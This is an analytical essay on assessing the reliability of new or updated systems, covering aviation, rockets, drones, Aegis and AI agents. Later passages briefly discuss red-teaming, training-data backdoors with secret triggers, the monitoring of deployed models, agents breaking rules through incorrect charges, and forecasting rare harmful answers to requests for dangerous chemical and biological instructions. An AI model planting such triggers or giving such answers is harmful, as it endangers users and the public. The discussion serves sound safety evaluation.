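High prior confidence can also be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy its rocket. Both had gone through expensive development and verification.

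### What an update does to the record

The strictest approach is to count only operation with the current software. On the day of an update, n is then zero and the formula gives no more than P, because a faulty new version might fail on its first use. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is similarly strict. It allows operating experience to count only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*. They call this too Draconian, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. Such a rule would also leave very little usable evidence for AI developers who replace their models every few months.

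At the other extreme, the assessor carries the whole record over to the new version. If the new version is certain to be no worse than the old one, this gives a safe first prediction. But Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that the prediction can become too optimistic once the assessor adds tests of the new version.

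Suppose there was a 10% chance that the old software failed once in 10 demands, and a 90% chance that it never failed. In the new version, the bad case is only one failure in 1,000 demands. The new version then passes 100 tests. An assessor who reused the old software's probabilities would almost rule out the bad case, because software that fails once in 10 demands would hardly ever pass 100 tests. But the improvement has made the remaining fault harder to find. Software that fails once in 1,000 demands passes 100 tests about 90% of the time, so the bad case is nearly as likely as before. The assessor would underestimate the expected failure rate by a factor of about 300.

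A more defensible approach is to count old evidence only as far as the assessor can justify believing that the change did not make the system less safe. Salako and colleagues give several possible reasons to believe this. Engineers may have fixed a known fault, in which case the assessor should ask how often similar fixes have made similar systems worse. They may have added an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe action, so the new system should fail only where the old one did. Or the old setting may have had more of the situations that tend to cause failures.

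A small doubt about the change can outweigh an excellent record. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 10,000 demands, and the assessor is 99% sure that its replacement is no worse but knows nothing else about it. By Littlewood and colleagues' formula, the worst-case expected failure rate is about 1 in 100, nearly all of it due to the 1% doubt. To lower that rate, the assessor needs tests of the replacement or other evidence of how bad it could be.

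A very long record in the old setting can even reduce confidence that a system is safe in the new one. Salako and colleagues consider a car that has driven in one city and is about to move to another. The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets a demanding safety goal in each city, and 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for it than the first. On these assumptions, clean miles in the first city raise confidence in the car's safety in the second up to about 460 million miles, and further clean miles lower it. After billions of clean miles, the car looks almost perfect in the first city, so "no more dangerous in the second" becomes a much stronger claim. The assessor's assumptions don't rule out a car that is almost perfect in one city and mediocre in another. Like other worst-case results, this one mostly shows that the assessor needs to say more about how the two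 cities are related.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this approach to a car that keeps the same city and software as winter turns to summer. They criticise the usual choice between reusing all the old evidence and discarding it. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they take as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and wants to show that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 in summer.

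After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, the same gain as from about 120 more summer scenarios. A winter scenario therefore counts for roughly an eighth as much as a summer one, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. This ratio depends heavily on the 90% figure, and the weather data don't establish that exact number. The ratio also applies only when carrying evidence from winter to summer. A company going from summer to winter, or from city streets to freeways as Waymo has done, would need some other reason to think the new setting is no more dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

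### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, so the family had decades of service when the 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. But the MAX had a new automatic function, MCAS, with no service record. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

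Half a century of 737 flights was good evidence about much of the 737 MAX, but it provided no evidence about MCAS, the flight-control software added to that model. The record could even mislead people about the danger of a false sensor reading, because the previous generation had no MCAS for such a reading to trigger.

The FAA asked experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself, to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the MCAS design reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without enough checking that they still applied. Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed turns and then modified it for low speeds. According to the House report, Boeing had finished its analysis of possible failures before this change and did not repeat the analysis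 afterward.

FAA rules require a manufacturer to reassess only the parts of an aircraft that it changes and those the changes affect. The review found that the FAA and Boeing had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or how pilots would cope. An assessor who checks separately whether each update made things worse could make the same mistake. If ten independent changes are each 99% likely to be harmless, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is harmful, even without considering how they interact.

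*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the 737 MAX as an example of how wrong an official safety claim can be. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that a new aircraft will have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flights, but the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong. The worst-case risk on the next flight is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is false, so claiming one failure in a trillion flights instead would hardly reduce it.

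After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which it expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The House report puts that lifetime at 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at 45. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. Under the staged-deployment formula, a crash caused by the system reduces P to zero, so there would have been no basis to keep flying the existing fleet, let alone expand it.

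The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years was probably also much too low. It works out to about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet accumulated little more than 100 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so at that rate the chance of a second crash in that time would have been only about 1%. The FAA assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake, but a Boeing test pilot had failed to respond quickly enough in a simulator before the aircraft entered service. After the second crash, the FAA had an independent team of safety, system and flight-test experts evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to the agency's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

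### When staged deployment fails

Like the 3/n rule, the formula treats every use as an independent trial, even though identical copies can all fail for the same reason. A fleet ten times larger drives ten times as many miles in a year, but its record for that year still covers only one winter.

Even with a correct estimate of the chance of a mishap, the operator would not know how many mishaps to expect. If the chance of trouble is 2.6% and failures are independent, any trouble would probably be a single crash. If every copy has the same fault and meets the same trigger, there could be hundreds of crashes before anyone can recall the cars. The operator could stagger updates so that a new fault reaches only part of the fleet at first.

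Past use is informative only if future use resembles it, and an adversary can deliberately make the two differ. Suppose a drone misidentifies its target when it sees a pattern that occurs in one ordinary scene in a million. It has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 scenes without making this mistake. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle. A record of failed attacks doesn't guarantee that later attacks will fail either, because the enemy also learns from the failures.

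Prior confidence that the software has no faults can carry over through such a change better than the clean record does. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that software with no faults will not fail however often each kind of input occurs, as long as the range of inputs and the required responses stay the same. Against an adaptive enemy, the assessor would therefore have to rely on P alone, and P would have to cover every input the enemy could produce. It is hard to see what could justify a high P for a neural network that recognises targets.

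An operator who uses staged deployment accepts some chance of a mishap at every stage. Bishop and colleagues say that their method cannot handle even one mishap, although a car with an acceptable failure rate will eventually have one. The chance that it has had one is already about 10% after it has covered a tenth of the average distance between mishaps. Engineers may then repair the fault, but repairs to a machine learning system might only make the failure rate fluctuate without lasting improvement.

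For some systems, even one mishap would be unacceptable, however much people learned from it. Suppose the operators of a missile-warning algorithm are 90% sure it has no dangerous faults, and will accept only a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous error over the next year. By the same formula, they would first need about 40,000 years of clean operation. They could instead run the algorithm alongside the existing system without letting it influence decisions, so its early errors would do no harm. That would build a record of its alarms, but it wouldn't show what watch officers do once they rely on it.

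## What happened to accident rates as earlier technologies gained experience

Aircraft and rockets have been in use long enough to test whether inexperience raises the accident rate. Their accident rates usually started high and then fell, partly because people repaired a particular machine and learned to operate it, and partly because better machines replaced it. Published charts often combine both effects in a single line.

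### Military drones

In the five years to fiscal 2005, the US Air Force lost 14.2 Predator drones per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 for the U-2 spy plane. Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported that the Predator had about 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours, and that its rate was falling faster than the F-16 fighter's had when that fleet was growing. In fiscal 2017 the Reaper, a larger successor, had four mishaps in the most serious category in 292,000 hours, or about 1.4 per 100,000, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018).

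The drop from 14.2 to 1.4 spans two designs, so it can't all come from one drone getting safer with use. But the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk each started with a high accident rate that fell sharply and then levelled off. Air Force Times credits the operators' growing practice, while an Air Force engineer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* credits changes to the design. Both probably helped, but annual rates can't separate their effects because crews gained practice in the same years that engineers modified the aircraft.

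Predator flight hours also tripled between fiscal 2007 and 2011, from about 79,000 to 239,000. If some of that growth came from longer flights, the accident rate per hour would fall even with no change in the danger of each landing. The Air Force also changed its definition of a serious mishap. In 2009, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the top category, Class A, meant a death, a permanent total disability, a lost aircraft or at least $1 million of damage. The Air Force has since raised the damage threshold to $2.5 million, which removes some accidents from the count.

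The accident rate for the Air Force's unmanned aircraft did not keep falling as they flew more. In fiscal 2023 they had 2.91 serious mishaps per 100,000 hours, the highest rate since 2016, and the Air Force lost six Reapers, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). A single year is weak evidence, since the Reaper's four mishaps in 2017 could reflect an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.5 per 100,000 hours. Still, the Reaper had been in combat for more than 15 years by 2023, so its early faults can't explain the losses.

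A fleet can also accumulate flight hours while its crews become less experienced. The U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center (2025) reported a drop in its aviators' experience while it was trying to bring the rate of Class A mishaps back below one per 100,000 hours. This doesn't prove that the drop caused the mishaps, but it means a fleet's total hours can be a poor measure of its operators' experience.

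### Airliners by generation

*Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) reports that airlines had one fatal accident for every 150,000 flights in the first two years of jet travel, or nearly 7 per million. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives ten-year averages of 0.12 to 0.14 per million flights for third-generation jets and 0.04 for the fourth generation, which began with the A320 in 1988.

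This comparison is mostly between aircraft designs. About 60% of jet flights in 2025 used fourth-generation aircraft. If older jets always had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and newer ones always had 0.04, the industry's rate would fall from 0.14 to 0.08 as the newer jets grew from 0% to 60% of flights, even though neither group had become safer.

Experience with earlier jets still contributed to safety by shaping the design of later ones. Fourth-generation jets have software that stops pilots from flying outside safe limits of speed and angle, a response to the loss-of-control accidents that had destroyed many earlier aircraft. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the fourth generation's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than the third's, over more than 293 million flights. The sample is large and the software is a plausible cause, but newer jets may also fly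 for richer airlines and from better airports, which could lower the rate too. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025, according to its *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°*.

Accident rates depend on which accidents are counted. Airbus lists three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights for 2025, or 0.09 per million. It excludes the June crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined the cause. Including it would raise the rate to 0.11 per million.

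### Space launchers by flight number

Rockets provide the clearest record of a design's first few uses, because every flight is numbered and failures are hard to hide. The Space Review counted the first flights of truly new launchers, and Seradata's *Analysis and Data* covers first and second flights. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) also included modified models, but only from developers with at least five earlier successes. The overall rates come from *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) and *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (Seradata, 2025).

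| Launches | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| First flights of truly new launchers, 1980–2002 | 48% (14 of 29) |
| First flights of brand-new launchers since 1990 | 50% |
| Second flights of those launchers | 30% |
| First and second flights of new or modified US models, experienced developers, 1980–2017 | 10% (15 of 151) |
| All US orbital launches, 1980–2015 | 6.5% (52 of 795) |
| All orbital launches worldwide, 2024 | 3% (8 of 259) |

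This is the strongest evidence here that new systems are riskier, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The 10% figure also suggests that a developer's experience carries over to its next rocket, although many of those models were only modified versions of rockets that already worked.

Some of the later improvement comes from abandoning bad rockets. If five of ten new designs fail on half their flights and the other five fail on one flight in 20, the average failure rate is 27.5%. If the owners of the bad designs give up after a few flights, the rate among the remaining designs is 5%. A chart of failure rates by flight number would then suggest learning, even though no design had become more reliable.

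Some improvement also comes from real learning. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which advises the US government on space programmes, analysed more than 800 American and European launches and found that experience with a family of rockets was among the strongest predictors of success. It attributes this to engineers finding and correcting defects. Cross and Vesely found that failures became less common over the first ten flights and then occurred more or less at random. They also give a curve in which the estimated chance of failure falls from 1 in 7 before the first flight to 1 in 75 after ten. The curve assumes that all ten flights succeed, so it shows how far an estimate should move after a run of successes rather than a measured improvement.

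Go and colleagues looked at the same industry by calendar year and found no such trend. Between 1980 and 2015, design errors and process errors, such as faulty assembly, occurred at a roughly constant rate, probably because manufacturers kept introducing and updating rockets, so some of the designs in use were always new or recently changed. An industry can therefore gain decades of experience while its accident rate barely changes, even if each design improves with use.

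### Reliability growth models

In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane noticed a regular pattern in tests of aircraft equipment. When Duane plotted cumulative failures against cumulative test time, with both axes on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line. Larry Crow later turned this into a statistical model at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, hence the name Crow-AMSAA. If T is total test time, the expected number of failures so far is

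N(T) = μTᵝ

and the current failure rate is

λ(T) = μβTᵝ⁻¹

The constant μ sets the scale, and β describes the trend. If β is below 1, the system is getting more reliable. If β is 1, the rate is constant, and if it is above 1, the system is getting worse.

With μ = 1, β = 0.5 and time in hours, testers see 10 failures in the first 100 hours, and the system is then failing about once every 20 hours. The next 10 failures take another 300 hours, after which it fails once every 40 hours. To reach one failure every 200 hours, the team needs 10,000 hours of testing and 100 failures in total. Each tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as much testing. By then, the lifetime average is one failure per 100 hours, twice the current rate.

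The failure rate falls only if engineers find the cause of each failure, fix it and retest. If they only restart the system after each failure, the failure rate stays constant (β = 1) however long they test. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* explains that the model assumes engineers make repairs during the test. If they wait until the end, they have measured only the unrepaired version and must estimate the reliability of the repaired one.

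The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) accepts reliability growth models for planning tests and, with checks, for tracking progress, but not for forecasting. Its panel expected proper validation to show that the models cannot predict reliability "past the very near future". A system tested and repaired in cold conditions may do worse when tested in heat, even though it has fewer faults. Adding new software functions can also lower reliability by more than the latest repairs raised it. Army planners allow for a drop in reliability between engineers' tests and realistic ones. In one planning example, the requirement is 65 hours between failures, and planners aim for 90 in development so that they can expect 81 with ordinary users.

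### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

A regulator can also use a record of failures to decide how much risk to permit. In 1952 an aircraft piston engine failed about once every 4,000 hours, and from 1953 American rules kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. Jet engines were far more reliable, and regulators relaxed the limit in steps under the ETOPS (extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes) rules. DeSantis describes most of these steps. The sources for the last two are the Federal Aviation Administration's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000) and Boeing (2011).

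| Maximum time from an airport | Year | Basis for permission |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977 | Exceptions for Caribbean routes with many airports and mild weather |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 250,000 engine hours, at most 5 shutdowns per 100,000 hours, and a year's experience for the airline |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | At most 2 shutdowns per 100,000 hours, and a year of flying under the 120-minute rule |
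| 207 minutes | 2000 | Limited permission for the Boeing 777, with extra equipment requirements |
| 330 minutes | 2011 | Approval for some 777 models |

The FAA could get this evidence because it counted engine shutdowns rather than crashes. At the shutdown rate allowed for 120-minute diversions, 5 per 100,000 engine hours, 250,000 engine hours would produce about 12 shutdowns, enough to estimate a rate. Longer routes also did not have to be riskier if the engines shut down less often. At that rate of 5 per 100,000 hours, the remaining engine has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping during a two-hour diversion. At 2 per 100,000, its chance of stopping during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000.

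This arithmetic assumes that the two engines fail independently. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 lost both engines because a mistake in converting units had left it with half the fuel it needed. A month later a United crew shut down both engines of another 767 when they overheated. Lynn Helms, then head of the FAA, worried less about the engines than about whether a single engine could power the de-icing and other essential systems. Boeing added backup electrical power and better fire suppression, and Helms reportedly became more favourable.

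The first months of ETOPS also revealed problems that no engine test would have found. Maintenance mistakes caused oil shortages that forced three engine shutdowns, and one FAA official admitted being surprised by how often engines had trouble. In a 1987 review for the FAA, Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers criticized the agency for never clearly stating how it assessed the risk. They also found it odd that an approved emergency procedure might be flown for the first time with passengers aboard. Airlines that had chosen to practise single-engine diversions had found problems to fix.

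### The Boeing 777

Under the 1988 rules, a new twin-engine airliner needed about two years of service before it could fly 180 minutes from an airport. Boeing wanted the 777 to be allowed to do this from its first day, because rival aircraft with three or four engines could cross the Pacific as soon as airlines received them.

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Special Conditions* (1994) let Boeing replace the service record with five kinds of evidence. Boeing had to design the engines to avoid shutdowns, where earlier rules had only required an aircraft to survive them. It had to show that its design eliminated the causes of past shutdowns, and to test those solutions in trials that included 3,000 cycles on an engine and 1,000 simulated airline flights on a complete aircraft. Failures in testing could be no more frequent or serious than those on aircraft already approved for 180 minutes.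 Boeing also had to fix every relevant problem before approval and promptly report any that appeared later.

One critic objected that the required reliability was too high for any test programme to demonstrate statistically. The FAA agreed, so it set no numerical shutdown rate for the tests. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 cycles without a shutdown exclude only rates above about 1 in 1,000 cycles, while the 180-minute standard is equivalent to 1 in 10,000 cycles for five-hour flights. The FAA argued that new engines mostly failed because of basic design or manufacturing faults, which hard enough testing would expose, and that 99% of the problems behind past shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 cycles.

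This argument is reasonable for familiar faults, but those were discovered across whole fleets of engines, and a fault that affects one engine in 50 may never show up on the one in the test. The same critic said that no completely new combination of aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough for 180 minutes at entry into service. The FAA pointed to the Airbus A320, whose engines had 14 shutdowns per 100,000 hours after four months and took 16 months to get down to 2. This apparent improvement is based on only two shutdowns in the first two years. If the four-month figure came from a single shutdown, the engines had run for about 7,000 hours, and an engine that already met the standard would have had a 13% chance of at least one shutdown in that time. The A320's record is therefore compatible with engines that met the standard from the start, though two shutdowns can't prove it.

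Pilots' representatives doubted that tests could replace daily airline use, and Airbus, which was selling the four-engine A340, also objected. European regulators compromised, offering 120 minutes at launch and 180 after 20,000 hours for engines derived from earlier models, or after 50,000 hours for the all-new engine. The FAA approved 180 minutes in May 1995, but United, the first airline to fly the 777, stayed at 120 for the first few months to reassure its pilots.

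The 777's later history mostly supports the FAA. In 2003 one flew over the Pacific for 177 minutes on a single engine and landed safely. DeSantis, who is sympathetic to the programme and had help from contacts at Boeing, wrote in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. His claim excludes a British Airways 777 that crashed just short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008, because the plane had already finished the long-distance part of its flight. Ice in the fuel system had starved both engines of fuel, more than 12 years after the 777 entered service. Nobody died, but a record of single-engine shutdowns does not measure the risk of one cause disabling both engines.

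Early approval has since become routine. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) describes an accelerated method that lets an airline start at up to 180 minutes, instead of starting at 75 or 90 and gaining about a year of experience. The method is weakest where the technology is new. Boeing designed the 787 for long routes from the outset, but regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two serious failures of its lithium-ion batteries.

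### Which parts of this history apply to AI

AI systems should become more reliable faster than aircraft did, provided that engineers can find and remove the cause of each failure. Software that fails on a given input will usually fail the same way every time, so engineers can often reproduce the fault. A good repair reaches every copy at once, whereas an airline has to modify its aircraft one by one and retrain its pilots. Developers can also run far more simulated trials than Boeing could run engine cycles.

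That condition is harder to meet with a neural network, because retraining it to correct one mistake may cause others. Frequent new versions also mean that many AI systems are always nearly new, just as many rockets are always on their first or second flight. In their worked example, Cross and Vesely credited a new rocket for reusing proven solid motors but gave it no credit for its avionics, because the software would be unique.

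ETOPS is a useful precedent where an AI system has a backup that fails for different reasons than the main system. A second copy of the same AI model would not meet that condition. A regulator could count how often the main system needs the backup, and allow wider use as that rate falls. A faster version of the 777's approval is harder to justify for AI, because the FAA knew from decades of engine shutdowns which faults to expect and how soon they appeared, and no comparable history exists for the serious failures of advanced AI.

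Flight hours may also be the wrong measure of exposure for weapons. They make sense for crashes, because a drone can crash at any time in the air, but the number of mistaken attacks depends on how often the system has to tell friend from enemy. An autonomous version of the Reaper could have a falling crash rate over hundreds of thousands of hours and still have almost no record of choosing targets.

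## What tests before deployment can and cannot show

Until people have used a system, most of the evidence for its safety comes from tests. Engineers usually begin with cheap, controlled tests and work up to realistic ones. They need every kind, because each finds faults that the others tend to miss.

| Kind of test | What testers do | Faults it tends to find | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
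| Bench evaluation | Run the system on stored examples with known answers | Common errors on familiar inputs | Errors on unfamiliar inputs, and mistakes people make with the output |
| Simulation | Put the system in an artificial world that reacts to it | Bad decisions in rare or dangerous situations | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Deliberate attack (red-teaming) | Try to make the system fail | Weaknesses an enemy could exploit | Attacks nobody thought of, and how often failures would happen in ordinary use |
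| Developmental testing | Engineers check a design against its requirements | Design faults and parts that don't work together | Requirements that were wrong from the start |
| Operational testing | Ordinary users run a production-like system in realistic conditions | Confusing displays, poor training and misplaced trust | Rare failures, and conditions too dangerous or expensive to stage |

Bench evaluations provide little evidence of how a model will perform in new conditions, because the test examples often come from the same collection as the training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model trained without data from below-freezing weather. The model will be inaccurate in the cold, but a test set from the same warm months would not reveal this. Accuracy can also fall after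 testing as dirt builds up on a sensor or someone updates its software. AI models can't reliably recognise inputs unlike those in their training data.

Red-teaming finds weaknesses but doesn't measure a failure rate. If a tester breaks a system in 30 of 100 attempts, it won't necessarily fail in 30% of ordinary uses, because the tester designed the attempts to break it. Some attacks are nearly impossible to find by testing. An attacker who tampers with training data can make a model behave normally until its input contains a secret trigger, and testers can't try every possible trigger. Where such an attack would degrade the model's general performance, the National Academies recommend a monitor that tracks the model in use. Testers can simulate an attack to check whether the monitor detects it, though the monitor might still miss a trigger that causes a single wrong identification.

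### How the US Navy tested Aegis

Aegis is an air-defence system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The US General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the operational tests of Aegis and five other weapons. GAO published *Weapons Testing* on 26 July 1988, 23 days after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, but had finished its fieldwork in March.

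The Navy was buying a new version of Aegis for its destroyers. It had tested the new radar only on land, at Moorestown, New Jersey, with one radar array instead of four, pre-production computers and no missiles to fire. Its evidence that the system could hit targets came from simulations of a closely related version and from sea trials of an older version aboard cruisers of the same class as the Vincennes.

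The sea trials were more realistic, but the crews knew a lot about what was coming. Before each test of electronic countermeasures, aircraft dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar) and left the area, which gave away the time and direction of the test. Notices gave the timing to within six to eight hours and named the aircraft that would launch the target drones, so crews could work out the type of drone. Safety rules and the shape of the test range meant drones could come only from a predictable direction, and Navy testers told GAO it was easy to know where to look.

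They also argued that these warnings didn't matter, because Aegis could run fully automatically. That might be a good answer for a test of the machine alone, but on the Vincennes people decided whether to fire. In September 1983 the radar malfunctioned during a trial, which resumed after the ship returned to port for outside repairs. A ship in combat may not have that option. The Navy also ran too few tests of each scenario to get statistically valid results.

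Tests of other weapons had weaknesses too. In *Weapons Testing*, GAO's testimony to Congress on the same review, Chelimsky (1988) said that the operators in four of the six cases were not typical, usually because they were unusually skilled "golden crews". Aegis had ordinary crews. The Air Force tested the heat-seeking Maverick missile on old tanks with heat signatures an estimated 200°C hotter than those of tanks in service. The Navy made only eight operational test flights of its conventional Tomahawk cruise missile before deciding on full production. Even eight successes would have ruled out only failure rates above about 31%.

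### What the Aegis tests say about the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data. The airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's large screens couldn't show altitude as it changed, and the captain relied on spoken reports. He decided to fire only seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft.

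GAO's criticisms show that the Navy had little evidence of how a surprised crew would perform. GAO had warned in an earlier report that the Aegis cruiser would enter service without a full demonstration in representative combat conditions, because the services lacked realistic target drones and jamming simulators.

But this doesn't establish that poor testing caused the shootdown. GAO's unclassified findings on Aegis cover detecting, tracking and hitting targets, not avoiding shots at airliners. Harder versions of the same tests, with more surprise and more jamming, might have encouraged crews to fire sooner. If every aircraft in a test is hostile, a crew that shoots at everything gets a perfect score. A more relevant test would have had airliners and fighters leaving the same airfield while the crew dealt with an attack by boats, and would have counted shots at airliners as well as missed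 targets.

Such a test might have exposed the problem with the altitude display, which did not show how altitude was changing. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of these changes. Jaffe had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of Aegis.

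Nobody has settled why the crew reported a descent. Stress may have led them to see the attack they expected, or they may have mistaken falling range for falling altitude. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. In that case, anyone who then asked about the old number would have got the altitude of the Navy plane.

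The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone would have settled the captain's decision, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. Crowe still wanted the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The defence secretary said the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

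### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Bench evaluations of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, usually report accuracy from a single run, which can hide a lot of variation. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding on each independent try will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it will succeed all five times only 59% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends counting how often every trial succeeds, leaves the right data behind, and causes no side effects.

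Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The customer-service set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 were removed because other researchers had found errors in them. Agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team also reworded each task in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

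If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five attempts give a score of 1, and four give 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success. On the general-assistant tasks, however, they were not noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which users need to decide when to check the work.

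Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic harm that an agent does only 1% of the time. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were minor or moderate. In customer service, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

An agent can still make severe errors and get a high score on the separate safety measure. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent with minor violations on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with severe violations on 1%. For high-stakes uses, evaluators should report the rate of severe errors separately. They should also check the violation labels, since another language model assigned them in this study.

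The sample is also small for this purpose. Running 165 tasks five times each gives 825 runs. Even if none of them had a severe error, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 0.36%. That figure assumes the runs are independent, which five attempts at the same task are not.

### Forecasting failures that tests are too small to find

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. No ordinary test would be large enough to find a failure that rare.

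Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look for warning signs in prompts that have not yet caused a failure. A language model's answers vary, so a prompt that it nearly always refuses might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers estimate this probability for each test prompt, then use the ten highest values to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. If p is the failure probability of the worst of n prompts, they found that approximately

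−ln(−ln p) = c + d × ln n

where c and d come from fitting a straight line to those ten values. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 once in 1,000. The formula then predicts about 1 in 180 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 50 for the worst of 100,000.

The tests used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk from 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, forecasts of the worst prompt were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 34% were too low. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that failures are likely at scale, but not to certify that a failure rate is below a strict limit.

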